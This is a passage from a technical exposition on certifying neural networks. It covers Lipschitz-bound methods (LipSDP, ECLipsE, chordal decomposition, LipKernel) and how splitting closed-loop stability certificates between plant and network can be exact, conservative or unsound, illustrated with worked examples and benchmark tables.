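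### Eliminating one layer at a time

Most blocks of LipSDP's matrix are zero, as in the whole-loop matrix. The nonzero blocks lie on the diagonal and directly beside it, a pattern called block-tridiagonal. Xu and Sivaranjani use this pattern to test the whole matrix through a sequence of small matrices, with the same elimination method used to solve linear equations.

Start with Δx, which appears only in ‖Δx‖² − ΔxᵀW₁ᵀΛ₁Δw⁽¹⁾. For a given Δw⁽¹⁾, this expression is smallest at Δx = ½W₁ᵀΛ₁Δw⁽¹⁾. Inserting that value removes Δx and changes the next diagonal block from Λ₁ to Λ₁ − ¼Λ₁W₁W₁ᵀΛ₁. Eliminating Δw⁽¹⁾ changes the block after that in the same way, and so on through the network:

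M₀ = I

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ΛᵢWᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢᵀΛᵢ

LipSDP's matrix is positive definite exactly when every Mᵢ is positive definite and Mₗ₋₁ − F WₗᵀWₗ is too. For given multipliers, the tightest bound that follows is

L² = largest eigenvalue of WₗMₗ₋₁⁻¹Wₗᵀ

Xu and Sivaranjani print the final product as WₗᵀWₗMₗ₋₁⁻¹ and take its largest singular value. This matrix is generally not symmetric, so its largest singular value can exceed its largest eigenvalue. The printed formula is still sound but can be looser, so code should use the symmetric form above.

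### Choosing the multipliers

The elimination is exact, but it requires the multipliers. LipSDP optimizes all of them together, which needs the large matrix again. ECLipsE, the first of two algorithms by Xu and Sivaranjani, goes through the network from the input and fixes the multipliers of one layer at a time. At layer i it already knows Mᵢ₋₁, and it solves

maximize cᵢ subject to Mᵢ ⪰ cᵢWᵢ₊₁ᵀWᵢ₊₁

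The optimal 1/cᵢ is the squared Lipschitz bound of a shorter network that ends with Wᵢ₊₁ as its output layer, so each step minimizes the bound for the network up to that point.

Mᵢ is quadratic in the unknown Λᵢ, so the constraint is not yet an LMI. With R for the symmetric square root of WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ, the Schur complement turns it into one:

[Λᵢ − cᵢWᵢ₊₁ᵀWᵢ₊₁, ½ΛᵢR; ½RΛᵢ, I] ⪰ 0

This matrix has two rows per neuron in layer i, regardless of the network's depth. The small program always has a solution, so the algorithm can run to completion.

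The second algorithm, ECLipsE-Fast, solves no semidefinite program. It uses one multiplier λᵢ for the whole layer and ignores Wᵢ₊₁. Let σ be the largest eigenvalue of WᵢMᵢ₋₁⁻¹Wᵢᵀ. The smallest eigenvalue of Mᵢ is then λᵢ − ¼λᵢ²σ, which is largest at

λᵢ = 2/σ

With this choice, every eigenvalue of Mᵢ is at least 1/σ, so the next layer multiplies the squared bound by at most ‖Wᵢ₊₁‖². The same holds for every layer, so ECLipsE-Fast never gives a worse bound than the product of the norms.

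### A worked example

Return to W₁ = diag(2, 1) and W₂ = diag(1, 2), and give the two neurons the multipliers a and b. Since W₁W₁ᵀ = diag(4, 1),

M₁ = diag(a − a², b − b²/4)

and L² is the larger of 1/(a − a²) and 4/(b − b²/4). The best choices are a = 1/2 and b = 2. Both expressions then equal 4, so L = 2, the true value.

ECLipsE-Fast sets both multipliers to 2/4 = 0.5. This gives M₁ = diag(1/4, 7/16) and L² = 64/7, so L ≈ 3.02. The best common multiplier is 0.8, which makes both expressions equal to 6.25.

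| Method | a | b | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | | | 4 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.02 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| ECLipsE | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

With one hidden layer, ECLipsE and LipSDP-Neuron solve the same problem. In deeper networks, ECLipsE can lose tightness because it fixes the early multipliers before it processes the later layers. For example, adding a hidden layer with identity weights gives the matrices diag(2, 1), I and diag(1, 2). The true constant is still 2. ECLipsE's first step maximizes c₁ subject to M₁ ⪰ c₁I. The first neuron limits c₁ to 1/4, and any b between about 0.27 and 3.73 achieves this maximum. If the solver returns b = 2, the final bound is 2, but if it returns a value near 0.27, the final bound is close to 4. LipSDP-Neuron avoids this because its program includes the output layer, which doubles the second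 coordinate.

Interior-point solvers tend to return a point well inside the set of optimal solutions, so a choice this bad is unlikely in practice. In Xu and Sivaranjani's experiments, ECLipsE's bounds were at most about 1 percent above those of LipSDP-Neuron whenever both methods finished.

### Splitting the matrix into overlapping blocks

Chordal decomposition also replaces the large matrix with small ones, but it still optimizes all multipliers together. It covers the block-tridiagonal matrix with overlapping blocks, one for each pair of neighbouring layers. Where two blocks overlap, they share the diagonal block Λᵢ, and the solver decides how to divide it between them. Loop A's network shows the division:

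| Full matrix | | | First block | | | Second block | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The middle entry, 2, becomes 1 + 1. Each 2 × 2 block is positive semidefinite, and so is their sum.

A theorem from sparse matrix theory guarantees that nothing is lost: a matrix with this pattern is positive semidefinite exactly when it can be split into positive semidefinite blocks. One direction is immediate, because sums of positive semidefinite matrices are positive semidefinite. When the large matrix is positive definite, the elimination above supplies the split for the other direction. Give M₁ to the second block and leave Λ₁ − M₁ = ¼Λ₁W₁W₁ᵀΛ₁ in the first, then continue in the same way. The split program is therefore feasible for exactly the same F and multipliers as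 LipSDP, and both give the same bound. ("Chordal" refers to a property of the graph that connects two rows whenever their shared entry can be nonzero.)

*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* tests this method, Chordal-LipSDP, on 50 random networks with 10 to 50 neurons per layer and 5 to 50 layers. It was much faster than LipSDP on deep networks, especially beyond 20 layers. It was not necessarily faster at 10 layers or fewer, probably because the solver must handle extra equations that tie the small blocks together. Some experiments use the banded multipliers mentioned earlier and produce much lower bounds, but according to a footnote added after publication, these multipliers do not, in general, certify the Lipschitz constant.

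### Supply rates for individual layers

The division of Λᵢ between neighbouring blocks also has a meaning in terms of dissipativity. Let Xₖ be the share that goes to the later block. The block for hidden layer k is then

[Xₖ₋₁, −½WₖᵀΛₖ; −½ΛₖWₖ, Λₖ − Xₖ] ⪰ 0

This condition proves that the layer, with input difference Δu and output difference Δy, satisfies

ΔuᵀXₖ₋₁Δu − ΔyᵀXₖΔy ≥ 0

The left-hand side is an incremental supply rate. It generalizes a gain bound by letting the matrices Xₖ₋₁ and Xₖ weight some directions more than others. Pauli and colleagues add these inequalities over all layers. Each hidden output is the next layer's input, so its term appears once with each sign and cancels, leaving only the terms for the network's input and output. With X₀ = I and Xₗ = F·I, the sum is ‖Δx‖² − F‖Δy‖² ≥ 0, which is the Lipschitz bound.

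The two terms don't have to match exactly. If one layer guarantees its inequality with Xₖ on the output side and the next layer needs Yₖ on the input side, Xₖ ⪰ Yₖ is enough, because the surplus only makes the total easier to satisfy. Two teams could therefore certify their layers separately if they agreed on the matrices beforehand.

But the right matrix depends on the layers that follow. Consider one input x that feeds two neurons with weight 1 each, as in the cosine-like network. Both Δw₁ and Δw₂ lie between 0 and Δx, so the hidden layer satisfies all three of these inequalities:

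- (Δw₁ − Δw₂)² ≤ Δx²
- ¼(Δw₁ + Δw₂)² ≤ Δx²
- ½(Δw₁² + Δw₂²) ≤ Δx²

If the output layer subtracts the two neurons, as the cosine-like network does, the inequality for the difference gives L ≤ 1. If the output layer adds them, that inequality gives no bound, because both outputs could change by any equal amount without violating it. The inequality for the sum gives L ≤ 2, the best bound that LipSDP can reach. The last inequality treats all directions alike and gives L ≤ 2 for both output layers, the same as the product of the norms. Someone who certifies the hidden layer without knowing the output layer must therefore either guess which directions will matter or accept the loose bound.

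Solving for all the matrices at once removes the guesswork. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, set up one LMI per layer, in which each Xₖ is an unknown shared by two neighbouring layers. They derive the LMIs by treating the network as a dynamical system with the layer number as time. ΔᵀXₖΔ is then an upper bound on the squared output difference that a difference Δ after layer k can cause. Because the LMIs are solved jointly, changing one layer can require new matrices for the others, but each LMI is only as large as its layer requires.

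### Convolutional layers

The per-layer form is most useful for convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights, the kernel, at every position of an image or signal. Such a layer can be written as an ordinary weight matrix, but the matrix is very large, with 16,384 columns for a 32 × 32 image with 16 channels (values per position).

Pauli and colleagues instead describe the convolution as a linear system whose state moves across the image in two directions and stores the values the kernel still needs. The size of the LMI then depends on the kernel size and the number of channels but not on the image size. For a 3 × 3 kernel with 16 input and 16 output channels, the LMI for the convolution and its activation functions is 96 × 96.

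This saving makes the bound less tight, because the matrix Xₖ must apply the same weighting at every position and may not link different positions. If the layer is followed by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, Xₖ must also be diagonal. Under these restrictions, the LMI for the convolution itself is exact for one-dimensional signals but only sufficient for images. The method also covers pooling layers, residual layers (which add a layer's input to its output), and GroupSort activations, which LipSDP's slope constraints exclude.

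LipKernel uses the layer conditions to construct networks instead of checking finished ones. For a fully connected layer, let Xₖ₋₁ = L₋ᵀL₋ be the matrix handed on by the previous layer. Training adjusts a positive diagonal matrix Γ and some free numbers, from which a fixed formula computes matrices U and V with UᵀU + VᵀV = I. The layer's weights and its output matrix are then

Wₖ = √2 Γ⁻¹VᵀL₋ and Xₖ = 2ΓUᵀUΓ

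With these substitutions and Λₖ = 2Γ², the layer's LMI holds for all values of the free numbers. Ordinary gradient training can therefore change those numbers without breaking the Lipschitz bound, and it optimizes the supply rates together with the weights. Convolutional layers need a longer formula that also constructs the matrix for the stored values. After training, they are standard convolutions, and Pauli and colleagues report that they run orders of magnitude faster than Lipschitz-bounded layers that compute convolutions through Fourier transforms.

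### Run times and tightness

Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on 40 random ReLU networks with four inputs and one output. They scaled each weight matrix to a random norm between 0.4 and 1.8, used a laptop with 16 GB of memory and stopped any method after 15 minutes. The table gives the bound and the run time for three of the networks:

| Layers × neurons per layer | Product of norms | ECLipsE-Fast | LipSDP-Layer | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Neuron |
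|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 80 | 4.02 | 3.54 (0.05 s) | 3.53 (125 s) | 3.08 (28 s) | 3.08 (303 s) |
| 50 × 40 | 260.8 | 191.7 (0.04 s) | 190.5 (216 s) | 137.4 (28 s) | 137.0 (499 s) |
| 100 × 100 | 95.3 | 74.6 (0.2 s) | none | 57.7 (189 s) | none |

Each fast algorithm nearly matches the LipSDP version with the same number of multipliers. Giving each neuron its own multiplier tightens the bound more than optimizing all layers jointly. The advantage over the product of the norms grows with depth and shrinks with width. With 80 neurons per layer, ECLipsE's bound is 77 percent of the product at 20 layers and 56 percent at 100 layers. At 50 layers, it is 38 percent of the product with 20 neurons per layer and 72 percent with 100 neurons per layer.

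For n hidden layers of m neurons, the estimated work grows as n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. Doubling the depth thus multiplies LipSDP's work by 16 and ECLipsE's by 2, but doubling the width multiplies both by 16. Width therefore limits ECLipsE more than depth does. With 50 layers, ECLipsE took 23 minutes at 200 neurons per layer and exceeded a 30-minute limit at 300, while ECLipsE-Fast handled 1,000 neurons per layer in 16 seconds.

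LipSDP can handle large networks too if the user splits them into pieces and multiplies the pieces' bounds. Fazlyab and colleagues bounded a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons by splitting it into pieces of five layers. The computation took 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer. Each split can loosen the bound, as multiplying layer norms does, because the direction that one piece amplifies most need not be the one to which the next piece is most sensitive. On a 50-layer network with 150 neurons per layer, ECLipsE-Fast gave a slightly tighter bound than LipSDP-Layer with splitting, and took 0.4 seconds instead of 93.

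Replacing the semidefinite solver with a faster general method has worked less well in these tests. LipDiff, which turns LipSDP into an eigenvalue problem that machine-learning software such as PyTorch can handle, ran on two large graphics processors. Its bounds were looser than the product of the norms on every network for which Xu and Sivaranjani report a normalized result. For a network with 50 layers of 40 neurons, its bound was 2.6 million times the product.

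Their comparison with CPLip, an older method by Combettes and Pesquet, looks wrong. They call CPLip the most accurate method on small networks, but on all 18 networks for which they print a CPLip bound, it is almost exactly half of LipSDP-Layer's, which suggests a missing factor of 2. Fazlyab and colleagues found LipSDP-Neuron tighter than CPLip on trained networks. CPLip's run time grows exponentially with depth. With 20 neurons per layer, it took 0.1 seconds for 10 layers and 159 seconds for 20 layers.

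Networks with random weights may not be a good guide to trained ones. Xu and Sivaranjani trained four three-layer networks, with 100 to 400 neurons per hidden layer, to recognize handwritten digits. All their methods gave very similar bounds on these networks, and they recommend ECLipsE-Fast for such networks. For a classifier, the Lipschitz bound L limits the effect of tampering with the input. If the chosen class scores at least m higher than every other class, no input change smaller than m/(√2 L) can alter the decision. Fazlyab and colleagues found lower Lipschitz bounds in classifiers trained to resist such changes than in classifiers trained normally.

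Controllers are usually shallow networks, for which speed rarely decides the choice of method. On a random network with five layers of 60 neurons, LipSDP-Neuron took 9.4 seconds to compute a bound of 2.390, ECLipsE took 3.6 seconds for 2.391, and ECLipsE-Fast took 0.005 seconds for 2.611. The product of the norms was 2.830. A user who certifies one finished controller can use the tightest of these methods, but a training procedure that recomputes the bound thousands of times may need the fastest.

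## When splitting the certificate keeps the closed-loop guarantee

The layer-by-layer methods reduce the network to one number, its Lipschitz bound, and bring in the plant only afterwards, in the small-gain test. The whole-loop program treats the plant and all neurons together but runs out of memory on deep networks. A compromise is to split the whole-loop inequality into a plant part and a network part that share a few matrices instead of one number. Such splits can be exact, conservative or unsound.

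An exact split replaces one matrix inequality with smaller ones that have a solution for the same P and multipliers. Any guarantee that follows from the original inequality also follows from the smaller ones, although the original may have no solution for some stable loops. Chordal decomposition is an exact split of LipSDP.

A conservative split never proves a false claim, but it fails to prove some true claims that the original inequality would prove. ECLipsE is conservative because it fixes the multipliers of the early layers before it processes the later ones.

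In an unsound split, all the small conditions can hold while the loop is unstable, usually because each condition is correct by itself but they describe different signals, regions or equilibria.

### Cutting the loop between the plant and the network

Wang and colleagues cut the loop at the two places where the plant and the network exchange signals. As before, the output weights belong to B, so the network's output is the output w of its last layer of neurons. In the whole-loop inequality, the plant's terms occupy only the blocks for x and w. The cut introduces three new unknown matrices, Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃, which appear in both halves. The plant half is

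[AᵀPA − P − Y₁, AᵀPB − Y₃; BᵀPA − Y₃ᵀ, BᵀPB − Y₂] ≺ 0

For a network with two layers of neurons, the network half requires this matrix to be negative definite:

| | x | w⁽¹⁾ | w⁽²⁾ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Y₁ | W₁ᵀΛ₁ | Y₃ |
| w⁽¹⁾ | Λ₁W₁ | −2Λ₁ | W₂ᵀΛ₂ |
| w⁽²⁾ | Y₃ᵀ | Λ₂W₂ | Y₂ − 2Λ₂ |

The entries follow the convention that counts each slope inequality twice. P appears only in the plant half, and the multipliers and hidden weights appear only in the network half.

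Wang and colleagues prove that this split is exact. If both halves hold, add zero rows and columns to the plant matrix for the inner neurons and add the two matrices. The Y matrices cancel, and the sum is the whole-loop matrix, which must then be negative definite. Conversely, suppose the whole-loop inequality holds. Because it is strict, it still holds after adding some small ε to the diagonal entries for x and w. Now choose

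Y₁ = AᵀPA − P + εI, Y₂ = BᵀPB + εI, Y₃ = AᵀPB

The plant half becomes −εI, and the network half becomes the whole-loop matrix with the small addition. Both are negative definite.

The Y matrices define a supply rate. The plant half implies that V(x⁺) − V(x) < xᵀY₁x + 2xᵀY₃w + wᵀY₂w whenever x and w are not both zero, and the network half implies that the right-hand side is never positive. In the earlier notation, R = −Y₁, S = −Y₃ᵀ and Q = −Y₂. Here the solver computes the supply rate together with P and the multipliers, whereas in the block method the user chooses it beforehand.

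For Loop A, the whole-loop certificate had P = 1 and the multipliers 0.8 and 1.4. With ε = 0.01, the recipe gives Y₁ = −0.74, Y₂ = 1.45 and Y₃ = −0.6. The plant half is then a diagonal matrix with both entries equal to −0.01. The network half, with all signs reversed, is

| | x | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.74 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| w₁ | −0.8 | 1.6 | −1.4 |
| w₂ | 0.6 | −1.4 | 1.35 |

Its leading minors are 0.74, 0.544 and 0.052, so it is positive definite and the split certificate is valid.

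This supply rate requires w/x to lie between −0.41 and 1.24. The function V = x² decreases exactly when w/x lies between −5/12 and 5/4, so the condition on the network is only slightly stricter than the plant needs. This choice also restores the freedom that the block method lost. The fixed supply rate could not certify an output weight of −1.4, but with this one, P = 1, Λ₁ = 1.3, Λ₂ = 1.4, Y₁ = −0.74, Y₂ = 1.97 and Y₃ = −0.7 satisfy both halves of the certificate for that weight.

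### Why the cross term is necessary

Wang and colleagues note that the small-gain test is a special case of the split that fixes Y₁ = −I, Y₂ = I/L and Y₃ = 0, where L is the square of the Lipschitz bound. The network half then becomes LipSDP, and the plant half becomes the small-gain LMI. Y₃ weights the product of x and w, so setting it to zero discards information about the sign of the network's output relative to its input.

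No choice of the other unknowns can make up for this in Loop A. Suppose that Y₃ = 0 and both halves hold. Multiplying the network half by (1, 1, 1) on both sides cancels all the multipliers and leaves Y₁ + Y₂ < 0. The diagonal entries of the plant half require −0.75P − Y₁ < 0 and 1.44P − Y₂ < 0. Together these give

1.44P < Y₂ < −Y₁ < 0.75P

which is impossible for a positive P. The vector (1, 1, 1) represents a network that returns its input unchanged, and the slope limits allow that network. Without Y₃, any inequality that admits w = x also admits w = −x, for which Loop A's plant diverges.

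### Reducing the network half to two layers

The exact split does not yet save much, because the network half still contains every neuron. Eliminating one signal at a time, starting with x, shrinks it, as in the recursion for Lipschitz bounds. But Y₃ links x directly to the last layer, so eliminating x creates a link between the first layer and the last. Eliminating the first layer then links the second layer to the last, and so on. Wang and colleagues compute the link at each step with a second recursion. At the end, only the last two layers remain, together with as many extra rows as the plant half has for its state and outside signals. Y₃ enters the result squared, and the extra rows come from the Schur complement that makes the condition linear again.

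The reduction requires numerical values for Y₁ and for the multipliers of every layer except the last. It is exact for the chosen values, so any conservatism comes from how they are chosen. For a network with 20 layers of 50 neurons and the simplest plant in the experiments, the whole-loop matrix has 1,004 rows and the reduced matrix has 104. With 5,000 layers, the whole-loop matrix has 250,004 rows and the reduced matrix still has 104. The reduced matrix does not grow with depth, but a wide layer next to the output still makes it large. For the docking controller, which has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the row count falls only from 522 to 266.

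An alternating search chooses the missing numbers. It starts from some negative definite Y₁, and each round has three steps:

1. A fast Lipschitz algorithm, such as ECLipsE, computes the multipliers of all layers except the last. If Y₁ is not −I, the search first changes the input coordinates so that the weighted length −xᵀY₁x becomes an ordinary squared length.
2. With these multipliers fixed, a semidefinite program chooses P, the last layer's multipliers, Y₂ and Y₃. It minimizes a number ν for which the plant half is at most νI. If ν is negative, the loop has a certificate.
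3. Otherwise, a second program fixes all multipliers, Y₂ and Y₃, and adjusts P and Y₁ to lower ν. Eliminating the layers from the output backwards turns the network half into a single upper limit on Y₁, so this program is small too.

If ν is still not negative, the new Y₁ starts the next round. After a set number of rounds, the algorithm stops and returns "unknown". The third step never raises ν, but the first step of the next round can, because it minimizes a Lipschitz bound rather than ν.

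Loop A passes in the first round. Given the starting value Y₁ = −1, the Lipschitz algorithm returns Λ₁ = 1. The values P = 1.36, Λ₂ = 1.816, Y₂ = 1.962 and Y₃ = −0.816 then satisfy both halves. The small-gain test fails with the same Y₁, so letting Y₂ and Y₃ vary is enough to certify this loop.

The search fails when the output weight is −1.4. The first diagonal entry of the plant half is 1 − 0.75P, so P must exceed 4/3. The second entry then requires Y₂ > 1.96P > 2.61. But multiplying the network half by (0, 1, 1) gives Y₂ < 2. The second step reaches ν ≈ 0.19 at best, with Y₂ ≈ 1.94 and Y₃ ≈ −0.76. With these values, the network half requires Y₁ ≤ −1. Y₁ already starts at −1, so the third step changes nothing and all later rounds repeat the first.

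This loop is globally stable, and the whole-loop program certifies it. The search does not find the certificate given earlier, which has Λ₁ = 1.3 and Y₁ = −0.74, because the tightest Lipschitz bound for the first neuron always has Λ₁ = −Y₁. The search can therefore return "unknown" even when the loop is stable and the exact split has a solution.

### Results for deep networks

Wang and colleagues tested the search on the two synthetic loops from the earlier comparison with the small-gain test, both of which include an uncertain component. They again used 50 neurons per layer and a 16 GB laptop. The table gives the smallest incremental gain from disturbance to error that each method certified. The results for the split and the small-gain test use the best Lipschitz algorithm at each depth. "None" means that the solver ran out of memory.

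| Layers | One state: whole loop | One state: split | One state: small gain | Five states: whole loop | Five states: split | Five states: small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.48 | 6.51 | 7.40 | 7.76 | 7.91 | 9.82 |
| 40 | 6.47 | 6.52 | 7.44 | 7.80 | 8.01 | 10.26 |
| 60 | 6.41 | 6.46 | 7.14 | 7.68 | 7.75 | 9.20 |
| 80 | none | 6.49 | 7.28 | none | 7.73 | 9.35 |
| 100 | none | 6.49 | 7.35 | none | 7.98 | 9.72 |
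| 5,000 | none | 6.92 | 7.61 | none | 7.72 | 10.29 |

When the whole-loop program finishes, the split's bound is at most 3 percent higher than the whole-loop bound. The small-gain bound is 11 to 15 percent higher for the one-state plant and 20 to 32 percent higher for the five-state plant. Chordal decomposition of the whole-loop inequality is an exact split, so it gave the same bounds as the whole-loop program, but it also ran out of memory at 80 layers. Although each of its matrices is small, their number grows with the network's depth.

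In the docking example, the whole-loop program certifies a gain of 1.15, the split certificate 1.23 and the small-gain test 1.79. Splitting removes seven eighths of the gap between the small-gain and whole-loop values. The controller has two hidden layers, so the whole-loop program still fits in memory. A user with only this controller to certify would therefore have no reason to split the certificate.

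The choice of Lipschitz algorithm affects both the split and the small-gain test. For the one-state plant with 20 layers, the split certifies 6.51 with the tightest algorithm and 8.60 with the loosest, and 8.60 is worse than the best small-gain result. In the docking example, the coupling matters more, and the split's worst result, 1.48, is better than every small-gain result.

LipDiff gave the tightest bounds for networks of up to 100 layers. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, however, its bounds were looser than the product of the layer norms. Both results may be right, since LipDiff improves its bound gradually and the tightness probably depends on the starting point and the number of iterations. At 5,000 layers, LipDiff ran out of memory and ECLipsE took more than an hour. The results in the last row come from a variant of ECLipsE-Fast.

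The split method may be able to certify lower gains than those reported, because an "unknown" at a lower gain could mean only that the search failed. Wang and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds and report that a few were usually enough. In a separate timing test with 20 neurons per layer, the split took about as long as the small-gain test. These times cover one run at the final gain and exclude the repeated runs needed to find it.

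### Conditions for recombining parts

The cut between plant and network is one case of a more general problem. Meissen, Lessard and colleagues (2014), in *Compositional Performance Certification of Interconnected Systems using ADMM*, consider any number of connected parts, each with its own quadratic supply rate. Two conditions guarantee a supply rate for the whole:

- Each part is dissipative with respect to its own supply rate.
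- After replacing each part's input with the signals that feed it, the sum of these supply rates never exceeds the supply rate claimed for the whole.

The sum of the parts' storage functions is then a storage function for the whole. For two blocks in a loop with no outside signals, it is enough that one supply rate is the negative of the other when both are written in the same signals. *Feedback Stability Analysis via Dissipativity with Dynamic Supply Rates* (2022) uses this condition for supply rates that involve filters, and obtains asymptotic stability when both blocks satisfy their inequalities strictly.

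Adding storage functions has a cost when more than one part has a state. For linear parts, and under mild conditions on the wiring, Meissen and colleagues prove that suitable supply rates exist exactly when the whole has a quadratic storage function without cross terms between the parts' states. A feedforward network has no state, so the cut between plant and network loses no cross terms. A cut between a plant and a controller with memory can lose a certificate:

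x⁺ = 1.2x − ξ, ξ⁺ = 0.5x − 0.2ξ

x is the state of Loop B's plant and ξ is the controller's state. Both eigenvalues of the loop have magnitude 0.51, so it is stable. But no function V = px² + qξ² with positive p and q can prove this, because V rises from p to 1.44p + 0.25q in one step from x = 1 and ξ = 0. A quadratic V with a cross term xξ can prove stability.

Meissen and colleagues also use an iterative method called ADMM to choose the parts' supply rates. A central program assigns a trial supply rate to each part, and a separate program for each part finds the nearest supply rate that can be proved for it. The central program then looks for the nearest set of supply rates that certifies the whole system, and the process repeats. Meissen and colleagues show that this problem meets conditions under which ADMM converges, whereas the alternating search for deep networks has no convergence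 guarantee. But the neural network's program in ADMM would have to contain all its neurons, unless a layer-wise split made that program smaller.

The certificate for the whole system can also be the largest of the subsystems' Lyapunov functions instead of their sum. *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (Zhang, Xiu and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach for systems such as truck platoons, with one function Vᵢ per subsystem. Each Vᵢ must fall at a fixed relative rate whenever it is at least χᵢⱼ(Vⱼ) for every neighbour j, where χᵢⱼ is an increasing function that satisfies a small-gain condition, χᵢⱼ(a) < a for every positive a. The largest Vᵢ is always at least χᵢⱼ(Vⱼ) for every neighbour, so the largest value keeps falling and the whole system converges. Because the check involves only neighbours, the certificate for a platoon of five trucks extends to longer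 platoons with the same structure.

### Splits that prove false claims

If Loop A's output weight is changed to −1.6, the slope at the equilibrium becomes 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1, so the equilibrium is unstable. From almost every start near 0, the state ends up alternating between about 0.32 and −0.32. Two plausible splits would still certify this loop.

In one of them, the supply rates do not match at the interface. The network team proves that tanh(tanh x) lies in the sector [0, 1] but leaves out the output weight. The plant team assumes that the network's output already includes the weight's size and analyses x⁺ = 0.5x − w. For every w in the sector, |x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x|, so the plant passes. Both calculations are correct, but w stands for a different signal in each. Mismatched units or signal order can cause the same error.

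Checking the assembled certificate catches such mistakes. If the split is exact or conservative, the final P and multipliers must also satisfy the whole-loop inequality. A separate program can substitute them into that inequality, along with the actual A, B and weights, and test definiteness by eliminating one layer at a time, without solving a semidefinite program or storing the whole matrix. No P and multipliers can pass this test for the loop above, because the loop is unstable and the sector limits are valid for it.

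In the other split, the layers are analysed about different equilibria. Suppose the second neuron's sector comes from an old set point at x = 1.1, where the first neuron's output was 0.8. For inputs between 0.6 and 1.0, the offset sector of tanh about 0.8 is [0.48, 0.64]. The loop's only equilibrium is at x = 0, where the second neuron's slope is 1, which is outside that sector. The first neuron's sector about 0 is [0, 1]. Multiplying the two sectors' upper limits would put the network's gain between 0 and 0.64 and the loop's slope between −0.52 and 0.5, so the loop would seem stable.

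Simpson-Porco points out that the equilibria of the connected system depend on the equations of all its parts. A team that sees only one part may not know where those equilibria are. The remedy is to compute the common equilibrium first, or to use equilibrium-independent supply rates, which hold about every equilibrium. Meissen and colleagues extend their result to these supply rates, and the condition for recombining them is unchanged. Slope limits that hold for all inputs serve the same purpose for a neural network.

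A split can also fail because its layer bounds hold only in a region that the loop may leave, even if it starts inside. For example, the bounds may hold only when both coordinates lie in [−1, 1]. The linear map that rotates the plane by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10 percent sends (1, 1) to about (0, 1.27). The second coordinate leaves the interval even though the squared distance to the origin falls from 2 to 1.62.

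The split certificate still needs the containment condition from the whole-loop theorem. This condition involves only P and the first layer's weights, so it fits in the plant half without adding a large matrix. Interval arithmetic then propagates the limits to the later layers. Local sectors change the entries of the network half but not its pattern of zeros, so the split is still exact. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) combines these steps for positive systems, whose states never become negative. It propagates a local sector bound through the layers and uses it to estimate the region of attraction. The whole-loop check above would not detect a missing containment condition or a wrong equilibrium, because it takes the sector limits as given.

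### Passive layers in series

Some layer properties do not survive a series connection at all. A passive layer's output never points against its input, so wᵀx ≥ 0. With a single signal, two passive layers in series are passive because each keeps the sign. With two signals, this can fail. Take the weight matrices

W₁ = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1] and W₂ = diag(1, 10)

Both are positive definite, so each is passive by itself. Their product and its symmetric part are

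W₂W₁ = [1, 0.9; 9, 10] and [1, 4.95; 4.95, 10]

The symmetric part has determinant 10 − 24.5 = −14.5, so it is indefinite. For example, the input (2, −1) gives the output (1.1, 8), and their inner product is 2.2 − 8 = −5.8.

The failure can destabilize a loop. Consider the continuous-time plant dx/dt = Jx − w with J = [0, −4; 4, 0]. By itself, it moves the state around a circle and neither adds nor removes energy. With either layer alone in the loop, ‖x‖² falls and the loop is stable. With both in series, the loop matrix is

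J − W₂W₁ = [−1, −4.9; −5, −10]

which has an eigenvalue of about 1.19, so the state diverges. Putting tanh neurons between the two layers does not help, because their slope at the origin is 1 and the equilibrium stays unstable.

Gain bounds compose in series because the terms for the inner signals cancel in the sum over all layers. But adding the passivity inequalities of two layers gives w₁ᵀx + w₂ᵀw₁ ≥ 0, where no terms cancel and the product of x and w₂ does not appear.

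This is also why the layer-by-layer methods give a gain but not a sign. The cross term that Loop A needs involves the network's input and its final output, and no inner layer has access to both. A chain of layer certificates can supply this term only if one of the two signals is carried through the whole chain. The second recursion in Wang and colleagues' reduction serves this purpose.

### Skip connections and recurrence

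Without Y₃, the matrix of the network half connects each layer only to its neighbours, forming a chain. Y₃ connects the two ends of this chain to make a ring. A skip connection, which feeds an early signal directly into a later layer, creates a smaller ring inside the network.

Splitting a ring into blocks for neighbouring signals is no longer exact. Take a ring of four signals, such as an input and three layers with one neuron each:

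| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The smallest eigenvalue is 1.5 − √2 ≈ 0.086, so the matrix is positive definite. Splitting it over the four neighbouring pairs would require four positive semidefinite 2 × 2 blocks, each with 1 or −1 off the diagonal. The diagonal entries of each such block add up to at least 2, so the total for all four blocks must be at least 8, but the diagonal entries of the matrix add up to only 6. A split proves that a matrix is positive semidefinite, but this example shows that a positive definite matrix may not have one.

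Larger blocks make the split exact again. With four signals in the ring, it is enough to use the blocks {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, which both include signal 4. In a longer ring, each block holds two neighbouring layers and one signal shared by all blocks. The best signal to share is the narrower end of the chain, which for a controller is usually the plant state or the command.

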